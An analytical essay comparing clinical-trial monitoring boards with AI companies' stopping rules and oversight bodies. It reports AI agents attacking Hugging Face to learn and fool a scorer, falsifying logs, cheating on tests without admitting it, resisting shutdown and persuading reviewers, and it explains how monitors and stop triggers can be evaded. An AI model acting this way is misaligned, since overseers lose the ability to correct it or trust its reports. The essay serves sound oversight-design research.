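The commentators Sharfstein and Psaty, quoted in AJMC's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study*, warned that repeated leaks might force the FDA to require complete safety studies before approval. A sponsor would then have no need to see interim results, but patients would wait years longer for drugs that turn out to be safe.

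### The RECORD trial

In their editorial, Drazen and Wood accused companies of more deliberate interference. They described cases in which a company unblinded trial data itself instead of letting its monitoring board do its job (reproduced in Soltan, 2010, *In the interest of thoroughness…*). They added that outsiders had come to see the boards as serving the sponsor.

RECORD, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, fits that description. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) was selling more than $3 billion of the drug a year. In May 2007, Nissen and a colleague submitted an analysis of 42 trials to a journal. They estimated that the risk of a heart attack was 1.43 times as high with rosiglitazone as without it. One of the reviewers broke the journal's rules by sending the manuscript to GSK, which then decided to unblind RECORD and publish interim results. According to MDedge, the trial was then less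 than two-thirds of the way through its planned six years.

GSK had appointed a steering committee of academics, who would normally have authority over whether to publish. *Setting the RECORD Straight* (Nissen, 2010) quotes company e-mails released by the US Senate Finance Committee. One official wrote that if the academics feared publication would ruin the trial, GSK would tell them that the decision had been made and to "live with it". The steering committee agreed to publish, without knowing that GSK had unblinded the trial about two weeks earlier.

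GSK misled the steering committee, which is separate from the monitoring board. But publishing the comparison also disclosed results that normally only the board and its statistician would see during a trial. The interim analysis was too small to show whether the drug was safe. RECORD continued and reported its final results in 2009, when GSK acknowledged that 40% of patients had stopped taking rosiglitazone by the end. This makes any harm harder to detect. The publicity can't account for most of the patients who stopped, because 27% had already done so by the interim analysis.

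Nissen was a party to this dispute, and his research centre had received money from several of GSK's competitors. His account of how the company handled the committee is still credible because it is based on GSK's own e-mails. The evidence is weaker for his suggestion that the company knew the results even earlier. At a meeting on 10 May, four days before GSK says it unblinded the trial, an executive asked him to suppose that the risk ratio was 1.12, close to the published figure of 1.11. That is suspicious, but the executive may have been guessing.

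Neither case shows how common such interference is, since a more discreet sponsor might never have been caught. Orexigen's disclosure became widely known because the company published it, and GSK's e-mails became widely known because the Senate investigated.

### Who decides at AI companies

The bodies that decide whether AI development continues have few of these protections.

| | Trial monitoring committee | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
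|---|---|---|---|
| Where the members come from | Outside the sponsor, which usually helps appoint them | Inside the company, whose leadership appoints them | Inside the company |
| Financial interest | A fee | Employment | Employment |
| Who prepares the evidence | An independent statistician | Mainly company staff | Mainly company staff, with outside review in some cases |
| Who can overrule them | The sponsor | The company's leadership, overseen by a board committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve in some cases |

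By clinical trial standards, everyone in the last two columns would have a disqualifying conflict of interest. However, they know the models far better than most outsiders could. Where independence and knowledge conflict, the companies have almost entirely favoured knowledge.

OpenAI's board committee and Anthropic's trust are further removed from daily commercial pressure, and the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. But both bodies learn about the models largely from the people they oversee. RECORD's steering committee also had formal authority, but it made its decision without knowing the most important fact. There is no evidence that either AI company has misled its overseers in this way, though the overseers would have difficulty finding out if one had.

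The staff on call at OpenAI depend on AI models to assemble the evidence behind each alert. If a reviewing model left one incriminating step out of its account, the staff could reach the wrong conclusion without anyone having argued for it.

### When the system under review can argue

Unlike a drug under review by a monitoring committee, a language model can explain its own actions, answer a reviewer's questions and help write the case for its release. How much this matters depends on how persuasive such models are.

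In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people held almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or a leading AI model, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

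The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
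| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. Afterwards they used more facts but were not significantly more persuasive. The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI in the same experiment.

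The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner gave them false information.

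The fourth experiment measured action through donations. Participants received a £1 bonus. After talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, they could give any part of the bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new donation.

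### How far this resembles a safety review

A reviewer who has to judge a model quickly from a mass of text is rather like the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Both face more claims than they can check, and the claims arrive faster than they can think of objections. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert makes the two situations more alike. The obvious precaution is to limit how much the model may write to the people judging it, because that was the one change that removed the AI's advantage in the study.

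The experiments are a poor guide in other respects. Participants were alone and heard only one side, whereas committee members can question each other, consult the records or ask a critic to reply. Opinions on policy depend partly on values, but a test can settle whether a model can break into a server. A person who gives away part of a £1 bonus risks very little, while a reviewer who wrongly approves a dangerous model could be responsible for a disaster.

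Reviewers are also experts, which may make them harder to persuade. In the policy experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the topic and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Knowledge appears to have given limited protection, but a well-informed online volunteer still knows far less than a professional expert.

The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a machine. They cite a separate study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But those labels identified only the author. A safety reviewer would also know that the author might benefit from the reviewer's decision, which is a much better reason for suspicion.

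Finally, the researchers told the models to argue, so the experiments show what models can do when instructed but give no evidence that one would try to talk a reviewer out of a stop on its own initiative. As with hidden abilities, though, the instruction could come from a developer, who would break no rule by asking a model to write the most convincing case for its own release.

Although the effect fades, it can still influence a committee that votes the same afternoon. Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes immediately and then months later, so their results can't show whether waiting until the next day to vote would help.

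### Is a committee easier to manipulate than a rule?

The case for committees is that people can notice when a score is misleading. For example, OpenAI's staff distrusted Astra's perfect score on a benchmark and built a new test. A rule that only compared the first score with a threshold would have accepted it.

But people often fail to notice when a model is hiding its ability. In the auditing game, the testers at first judged only one model fit for release, and that model was hiding its ability. Anything that fools a fixed rule can also fool a committee that relies on test scores. The committee may have other evidence that reveals the deception, but, unlike a rule, it has members whom someone can persuade to change their minds.

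A committee protects well against mistakes that its members make independently, but less well against errors that someone induces on purpose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five members has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and that the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the committee wrongly clears the model 6% of the time. If a persuasive argument raises each member's chance to 35%, the committee's error rate about quadruples, to 24%. If the argument also tends to sway the same members together, the committee's error rate could approach 35%, the same as a single member's.

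Current evidence doesn't show whether rules or committees are easier to manipulate. Gan and colleagues brought a small model's score to within two points of a target, and Hackenburg and colleagues moved opinions by about 13 points, but these results aren't comparable because test scores and opinions are measured on different scales. Manipulating a score this way also requires access to train the model, and persuading committee members requires a way to reach them. A developer usually has both kinds of access, while an outside critic has neither.

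Researchers could compare fixed rules and human reviewers directly by extending the auditing game. They would prepare several models, some with hidden dangerous abilities, then apply a fixed rule to the models' test scores and show the same scores to panels of experienced reviewers. Half the panels would also receive an AI's written argument for release. Researchers could then compare the effects of both kinds of manipulation by counting the dangerous models that the rule and each set of panels cleared. They would also count the harmless models that each stopped, to measure the downside of resisting manipulation.

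## Keeping the system's own outputs out of the stopping trigger

Persuading a reviewer and lowering a test score both change the evidence on which a stop depends. An AI system can do either without disobeying anyone. Suppose people order a stop when the evidence f(y, z) passes a limit, where y is whatever the system produces and z is everything it cannot affect. Then

P(the system stops) = P(f(y, z) passes the limit) × P(the system obeys the order)

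A perfectly obedient system makes the last factor 1. But if the evidence depends on y alone, the system can choose outputs that make the first factor 0.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) work out what human control requires besides obedience. In their model, the system acts, a person decides whether to request a shutdown, the system responds, and the person gains or loses. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could disobey a request to stop by opening a new chat window, or it could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, which would not be disobedience.

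They set three conditions. U is the value of the outcome to the person, and 0 is a neutral level.

- Obedience: P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. The "do" means that somebody makes the request regardless of circumstances, so the system must comply even with requests it would never normally receive.
- Vigilance: the person requests a shutdown whenever, given what he or she knows, the expected U is lower if the system continues than if it shuts down.
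- Caution: the expected U after a shutdown is at least 0.

Caution prevents a system from making itself indispensable, for example by taking over an electricity grid that would fail without it. A vigilant person would have no reason to switch such a system off.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system has an expected U of at least 0 if it is obedient and cautious and ensures vigilance. A vigilant person asks for a shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and an obedient system complies. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The person therefore does at least as well on average as they would by always shutting the system down, and caution guarantees that always shutting it down has an expected U of at least 0.

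They also prove that obedience and vigilance are together equivalent to a kind of human control. After any change in the person's values or behaviour that left vigilance intact, the person would still do at least as well as by shutting the system down. Any gap in obedience or vigilance breaks this guarantee, because it is always possible to construct values under which that gap is disastrous.

In one example, a system manipulates a person and then obeys them. The person is equally likely to prefer shutdown or not, and without manipulation asks for exactly what he or she prefers. After manipulation, the person may fail to ask for a shutdown even when it is needed, which results in a loss of 4. The designers have tried to make the system indifferent to shutdown by compensating it for any reward that a shutdown would take away. The system still manipulates the person, because doing so raises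 its reward for the task itself, and it then follows whatever instruction it gets. The person's expected value is −1/4, which is worse than shutting the system down at the start.

So a system can weaken the trigger without any motive to avoid shutdown.

The conditions are hard to build into a real system. Vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true values, and a developer who could write those down could just build a system to pursue them. Carey and Everitt suggest ways to approximate vigilance, such as training a system to explain the consequences of its plans, having AI advisers debate them, or inspecting the system's internal workings to detect lying. The explanations and debates are AI outputs too, so they can help only if something else ensures they are truthful.

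### The off-switch game

Another approach is to design a system that benefits from leaving the decision to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow or block it. The robot aims to maximise the action's value to the person, U, but is unsure what U is.

A rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without waiting, the robot can get the better of E[U] from acting and 0 from switching off. Its incentive to defer is the difference:

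E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The incentive to defer is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. Suppose U is 10 with a probability of 90% and −50 with a probability of 10%. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 5, or 4. Waiting has an expected value of 9, because the person blocks the harmful action, so the incentive to defer is 5.

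The result depends on the person judging well. If the person blocked every harmful action but also blocked 60% of the good ones, waiting would be worth only 3.6, and the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

Manipulation breaks the same assumption. If the system has already convinced the person that every action is good, the person approves everything and waiting is worth 4, the same as acting at once. The off switch still works but no longer protects anyone. The robot in the game has no reason to manipulate the person because it gains only when the person does. But a model trained to pass tests or hold people's attention may have a different goal.

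Even a system that shares the person's goal exactly may bypass the person when each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant helps delete files. The person knows which operating system version the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code works on. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

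| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best joint policy, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational.

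The assistant could safely leave every decision to the overseer if it could pass on everything it knew. But Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less than it would with no communication. An overseer who relies on full disclosure is also trusting the assistant's own report again.

### Influencing the button

Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of their shutdown button, even when they have to give up something else they value. In one of his theorems, the agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. It will reliably choose to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

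For example, an agent might value continuing at 10 and being shut down at 4. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, the chance of a press is 50%, and its expected value is 7. If it can cut that chance to 10%, its expected value is 9.4, so it would sacrifice up to 2.4 in value to interfere. According to the abstract of an earlier version of *The Shutdown Problem*, more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate the button.

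*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the theorem's six assumptions. Five require the agent's preferences and planning to be orderly. For example, its preferences must be transitive, and it must prefer a higher chance of a better outcome. The sixth is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Thorstad argues that the theorem ignores how a shutdown request can change an agent's preferences. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. Similarly, a shutdown request is evidence that someone expects harm, which should make continuing look worse to the agent. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also object to defying them, so the sixth assumption would fail. Thorstad concludes that the theorem does not show that agents about to cause a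 catastrophe would resist shutdown, unless someone also shows that those agents would be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

This is a good reply about obedience. But in his model, the person decides whether to make the request before the agent decides what to do about the button. An agent that shapes the evidence acts earlier, when it has no request to learn from. The reply covers that case only if we assume the agent also objects to misleading people who haven't yet asked it for anything.

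The experiments that Thorstad discusses have the same limit. Clear orders evidently help a great deal, but someone still has to see a reason to give them. In one experiment, researchers gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team eliminated the behaviour in three models by telling them exactly how to shut down.

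Developers could also try to remove the motive for interference by training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad objects that this reduces performance. In one of his examples, an agent can press a button to prolong a game and collect an extra coin. An ordinary agent learns to press it, but an indifferent agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra time would bring. The training would also leave other motives for interference, such as passing a test.

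### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 10% of AI systems of a certain kind are dangerous. A developer asks each system for a report on its own behaviour, and a dangerous system can always make its report look clean. Safe systems also produce clean reports, so after reading a clean report, the developer should still put the probability of danger at 10%.

An outside signal that the system can't affect flags 60% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones. Among 1,000 systems, it flags 60 of the 100 dangerous ones and 45 of the 900 safe ones. The probability that a flagged system is dangerous is 60/105, or 57%.

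| Evidence | Dangerous systems flagged | Safe systems flagged | Danger after a flag | Danger after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own report | 0% | 0% | No flags occur | 10% |
| Outside signal | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| Outside signal that dangerous systems can usually evade | 20% | 5% | 31% | 8.6% |

Whether these probabilities justify a stop depends on the possible gains and losses. If running a safe system gains 10 and running a dangerous one loses 50, as in the off-switch example, stopping is right when the probability of danger is above one in six. With only the reports, a vigilant person lets all 1,000 systems run, for an average gain of 4. All three of Carey and Everitt's conditions can hold even while every dangerous system keeps running, because vigilance depends on what the person knows. With the outside signal, the person stops the flagged systems and the average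 gain rises to 6.55.

A system's report about itself can still be useful when it counts against the system. If 10% of dangerous systems admitted to something alarming, and 1% of safe ones did so by mistake, an admission would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 53%. A rule could therefore let a system's statements trigger a halt but never prevent or cancel one.

### Ranking the signals

The table lists signals in order, from those a system can influence most easily to those it can barely influence. The order could change with the set-up, since a system with access to the servers that store its logs could rewrite them.

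| Signal | How the system can shape it | What it reveals about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations to people | By saying anything | A direct account, which may be false |
| Reasoning text | By writing something else or nothing | Often the most detailed evidence |
| Test scores | By holding back or cheating | Little |
| Logs kept outside it | By breaking into the recorder or feeding it false entries | Actions, with motives to be inferred |
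| Computing power used | By doing less, or by moving work elsewhere | Almost nothing |
| Third parties' reports | By hiding the effects or deceiving the people affected | Little beyond the damage done |

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that models' explanations of their own conduct were unreliable. Every model AISI checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests attempted it at least some of the time. Cheating here means going outside the scope of a task or breaking its rules, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. When asked, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate at 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, one of five models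 tested. More capable models did not consistently cheat more.

Reasoning text was also unreliable. AISI found that the models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action in question. In other cases, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

These findings are a reason not to assume that a model has followed the rules just because its reasoning text doesn't mention breaking them. The text is still useful, since any discussion of breaking a rule is a good reason to look closer.

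Test scores can be too low or too high, since a model may hold back or cheat. If the test is meant to show that a model behaves safely, successful cheating makes the model look safer.

Use of computing power is harder to disguise, because the developer can meter its own machines. But this metering doesn't cover work that a system does elsewhere. In one AISI test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert, which did not depend on the model's account of its actions.

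### What the July attack showed about scorers

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The three report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

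Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They worked out the answers by other means, but assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them, so they spent much of their effort on ways to fool it. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

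OpenAI was not using such a scorer. The agents could have had full marks by simply submitting their answers.

This complicates the case for undisclosed tests, because an agent that can reach other computers may search for a secret scorer. The scorer therefore has to be inaccessible to the agent as well as secret.

The attack also matters for stopping triggers that use AI reviewers. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about falsifying records always concerned the automated scorer, never people. But the AI reviewers in OpenAI's August procedure do much the same job as the scorer the agents imagined. If agents learned to falsify records for the scorer, they might also mislead the reviewers without planning to deceive the staff.

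About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified entries. All the falsifications they found were small tests of the technique, though they could have missed subtler ones. The transcripts came from agents linked to the incident, so the figure does not apply to OpenAI's agents in general.

In their reasoning, the agents correctly distinguished the log files inside their own work environments from the real record, which OpenAI kept elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent successfully altering that record afterwards, but could not rule it out. The falsified entries got into the record because the agents had changed what the recorder received. An outside log is therefore only as reliable as the connection that supplies its data. Even so, the agents could not keep their preparations out of the record.

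Surprisingly, the agents did little to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with full access could also have read it. The investigators learned much of what they know about the agents' motives from that reasoning. Reasoning text can therefore be informative even if a system could easily falsify it, at least until the system has a strong reason to do so. Developers who train models to avoid alarming reasoning risk giving them such a reason.

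### Tests that a model can recognise

Blinding protects a trial because participants who don't know which treatment they are taking can't act on that knowledge. The equivalent for an AI test would be a model that can't tell the test from real use, so that its behaviour in the test predicts its behaviour in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, removes this protection.

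In the score-ceiling experiment, Kimi K2.6 behaved differently when its reasoning questioned whether the test was genuine. The agents in the July attack went further and used a published paper about their test to predict how it would be marked. More capable models are likely to be better at both, and each published test gives them more information to use.

A good test can become much less informative if dangerous systems recognise it and behave well. Suppose a test would catch 60% of dangerous systems if they didn't recognise it, but they do 80% of the time. It then catches only 12% of them. If it still flags 5% of safe systems, a flag raises the probability that a system is dangerous from 10% to 21%, and a pass lowers it only to 9.3%.

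Trials can partly make up for failed blinding by measuring outcomes such as death. Patients may guess their treatment from its side effects, but the guess has less influence on whether they die than on how much pain they report. AI evaluators can also look for results that are hard to fake. If a model breaks into a server, that is better evidence of danger than a failure would be of safety, because a model can fail on purpose but can't succeed without the ability, unless it was given the answer.

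Evaluators can also make tests more realistic, for instance by replaying tasks from ordinary use. But a test of dangerous behaviour must give the system an opportunity to do harm, and such opportunities may be so rare in ordinary work that the system can recognise the test.

### What insulation costs

The signals that a system can least influence are often the least informative about why it acted. On 4 July, four days before the agents started the message board they used in the attack, heavy agent traffic caused an outage in an internal OpenAI software store. The outage led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and replaced the store with a clean copy. Within a day of the experiments restarting, agents were exchanging messages through the new store. The outage was a reliable sign that something was wrong,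 but nobody could tell from the traffic alone that agents would look for ways to cheat as soon as they had another chance.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar warning on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test. AISI learned only from the investigation that followed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The transfers were a good reason to stop and investigate, but they did not show what the agents were trying to do.

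Outside signals can also come late, because a third party can usually report a break-in only after it has begun. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, they had been inside its systems for two days.

Another drawback is false alarms. In the earlier example, the outside signal stops 45 safe systems for every 60 dangerous ones. To release more of the safe ones, a developer may want to ask each flagged system for an explanation and clear those that give a good one. Suppose this clears 80% of the safe systems but also half of the dangerous ones, which have learned what to say. The average gain falls from 6.55 to 5.41, because releasing a dangerous system does far more harm than releasing a safe one does good. With these numbers, asking for explanations raises the average gain only if fewer than 12% of the flagged dangerous systems can give one that gets them released.

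Reviewers could instead rely on logs and repeated tests, but reading the logs takes a lot of work. Wijk and colleagues had six days to review over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been safer, though it might have made many of the same mistakes.

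## Combining a fixed boundary with a committee

A developer can combine a fixed rule with a committee by basing the rule on an outside signal, which an AI system can hardly influence, and asking the committee to consider everything else. The rule and the committee's judgment will sometimes conflict, so the developer has to decide in advance which prevails.

### Who can overrule whom

There are three main ways to divide the power:

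- Free waiver: the committee may set aside a stop that the rule calls for.
- One-way override: the committee may stop a system that the rule would let continue, but it may not waive a stop.
- Waiver with notice: the committee may stop a system early or waive a stop, but it has to publish its reasons for each waiver and notify a body outside the company.

Suppose the rule misses 30% of dangerous systems and stops 5% of safe ones. The committee alone would miss 40% of dangerous systems and stop 10% of safe ones. These figures are invented, and they assume for now that the rule and the committee make errors independently.

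Under a one-way override, a dangerous system continues only when neither the rule nor the committee stops it, which happens in 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%, of cases. A safe system continues in 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of cases, so the false alarm rate rises to 14.5%.

If the committee can freely waive stops but not order them, a stop requires both the rule to trigger and the committee to agree. Together they catch 42% of dangerous systems (0.70 × 0.60) and miss 58%, though false alarms fall to 0.5%. If the committee can also order stops, the rule no longer affects the outcome, and the error rates are the committee's own.

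The effect of a waiver with notice depends on how the committee responds to publicity. For 28% of dangerous systems and 4.5% of safe ones, the rule would require a stop but the committee would prefer to release. Suppose that having to justify each waiver in public leads the committee to waive only a tenth of these stops for dangerous systems and half of them for safe ones. The miss rate is then 14.8% and the false alarm rate about 12.3%.

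The last two columns of the table assume, as in the earlier example, that 10% of systems are dangerous and that running a safe one gains 10.

| Arrangement | Dangers missed | Safe systems stopped | Average gain if a missed danger loses 50 | Average gain if it loses 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 30% | 5% | 7.05 | −6.45 |
| Committee alone, or free to stop and waive | 40% | 10% | 6.10 | −11.90 |
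| Both must agree | 58% | 0.5% | 6.06 | −20.05 |
| One-way override | 12% | 14.5% | 7.10 | 1.70 |
| Waiver with notice | 14.8% | 12.3% | 7.16 | 0.50 |

When missing a danger loses 50, the one-way override barely improves on the rule alone, because the extra false alarms cancel nearly all of the benefit. When it loses 500, the one-way override is clearly the best of the five. Allowing waivers helps only if the committee is at least about 3.5 times as likely to waive a mistaken stop as a correct one when missing a danger loses 50, and about 35 times as likely when it loses 500.

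Clinical trial committees can overrule a stopping boundary for benefit, but this is no precedent for allowing waivers of a danger boundary for AI systems. Waiving a danger boundary makes it more likely that an unsafe system will be found safe.

A one-way override is also harder to manipulate than a free waiver. A developer that wants to continue under a free waiver can either keep the score below the threshold or persuade the committee, whereas under a one-way override it has to do both.

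### When one evaluation feeds both

The fall in misses from 30% to 12% depends on the committee catching dangers that the rule misses. If both rely on the same evaluation and somebody manipulates it, the committee may miss everything that the rule misses, and misses would return to 30%. Adding the committee would then increase false alarms from 5% to between 10% and 14.5% without catching any more dangerous systems. If the manipulation also makes the rule less accurate, misses could exceed 30%.

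The committee therefore needs evidence that the rule does not use, such as outside logs, reports from affected companies, or tests designed by its own evaluators. It should also write down its judgement before learning whether the score crossed the boundary, because a reassuring score could make the members look less carefully. A company could mix models whose hidden abilities it already knows about into the ordinary reviews and count how many of them both the rule and the committee miss.

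### Reporting ignored advice in CAIRO6

CAIRO6, a Dutch cancer trial, combines numerical stopping rules with an advisory committee and a duty to report any committee advice that is ignored. Rovers, Bakkers and colleagues (2019) set out its protocol in *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*. The patients have bowel cancer that has spread to the lining of the abdomen. Surgeons remove the tumours and treat the abdomen with heated chemotherapy, and half the patients also receive ordinary chemotherapy before and after the operation.

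The trial plans to enrol 358 patients and has interim analyses after 80, 160 and 240 have completed treatment. Under the protocol, the trial stops at the first analysis if fewer than half the patients in the extra-chemotherapy group have had the complete operation. It also stops if the percentage of patients with major surgical complications is at least 20% higher in that group than in the other.

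A surgeon, an oncologist and a statistician, all independent of the sponsor, sit on the monitoring committee. The committee advises the steering committee, which makes the final decision. The steering committee sends every monitoring report to the ethics committee and must notify the ethics committee whenever it departs from any part of the advice. The ethics committee would therefore learn if the monitoring committee had advised continuing past a numerical stop, or if the steering committee had rejected advice to stop.

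The numerical stops still leave room for error. Each group has only about 40 patients at the first analysis, so even if the true completion rate for the operation were just 40%, the trial would have a 13% chance of passing. The phrase "20% higher" is also ambiguous. If 10 of 40 patients in the comparison group had major complications, the limit would be 12 if the increase is relative and 18 if it is in percentage points. An ethics committee can question a waiver much more easily if everyone agreed on the boundary beforehand.

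The override rule has had no public test in this trial. The review *Systemic chemotherapy in addition to CRS‐HIPEC for colorectal peritoneal metastases* reports that in the first-stage results, published in 2023, patients in the two groups had the operation equally often and had similar rates of surgical complications. CAIRO6 is therefore a good example of how to write such a rule, but it provides no evidence of what an ethics committee does when researchers ignore advice. The rule also relies on the steering committee to report its own refusals. It would be safer for the monitoring committee to report them directly to the ethics committee.

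### Outside evaluators who cannot stop anything

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its progress and committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. These commitments went further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which in June had recommended that developers engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of their risk reports.

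On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic counts evaluators as independent if they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

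Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing what they hide. Other evaluators have less freedom, because Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge |
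| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has first-tier access, which it is using to check what Anthropic's August risk report concluded about chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against its intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. The other two assessors are Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal activity, and Transluce.

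OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

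Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because the assessors get access chosen for particular projects. He is right about the difference, since a team with an employee's access can follow up a worry that nobody anticipated, which is much harder when the company has agreed only to a defined assessment.

Neither company's published terms let an evaluator halt a run or a release. Evaluators can still improve each company's decisions by supplying evidence that its staff did not produce, since evaluators and staff are then less likely to make the same errors. But the company chooses its evaluators, and they rely partly on its monitoring records, so they will repeat some of its mistakes.

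### Proposals that would let someone halt

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning such evaluators into supervisors. Every leading AI developer would have an independent team with an employee's access and the authority to block actions on a short, published list. The list might include starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of ability, and running agents outside a sandbox.

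All participating companies would contribute to a fund from which an independent body would pay the supervisors, so no company could retaliate against a supervisor by cutting off their pay. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the company, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to order a halt would not report to the chief executive.

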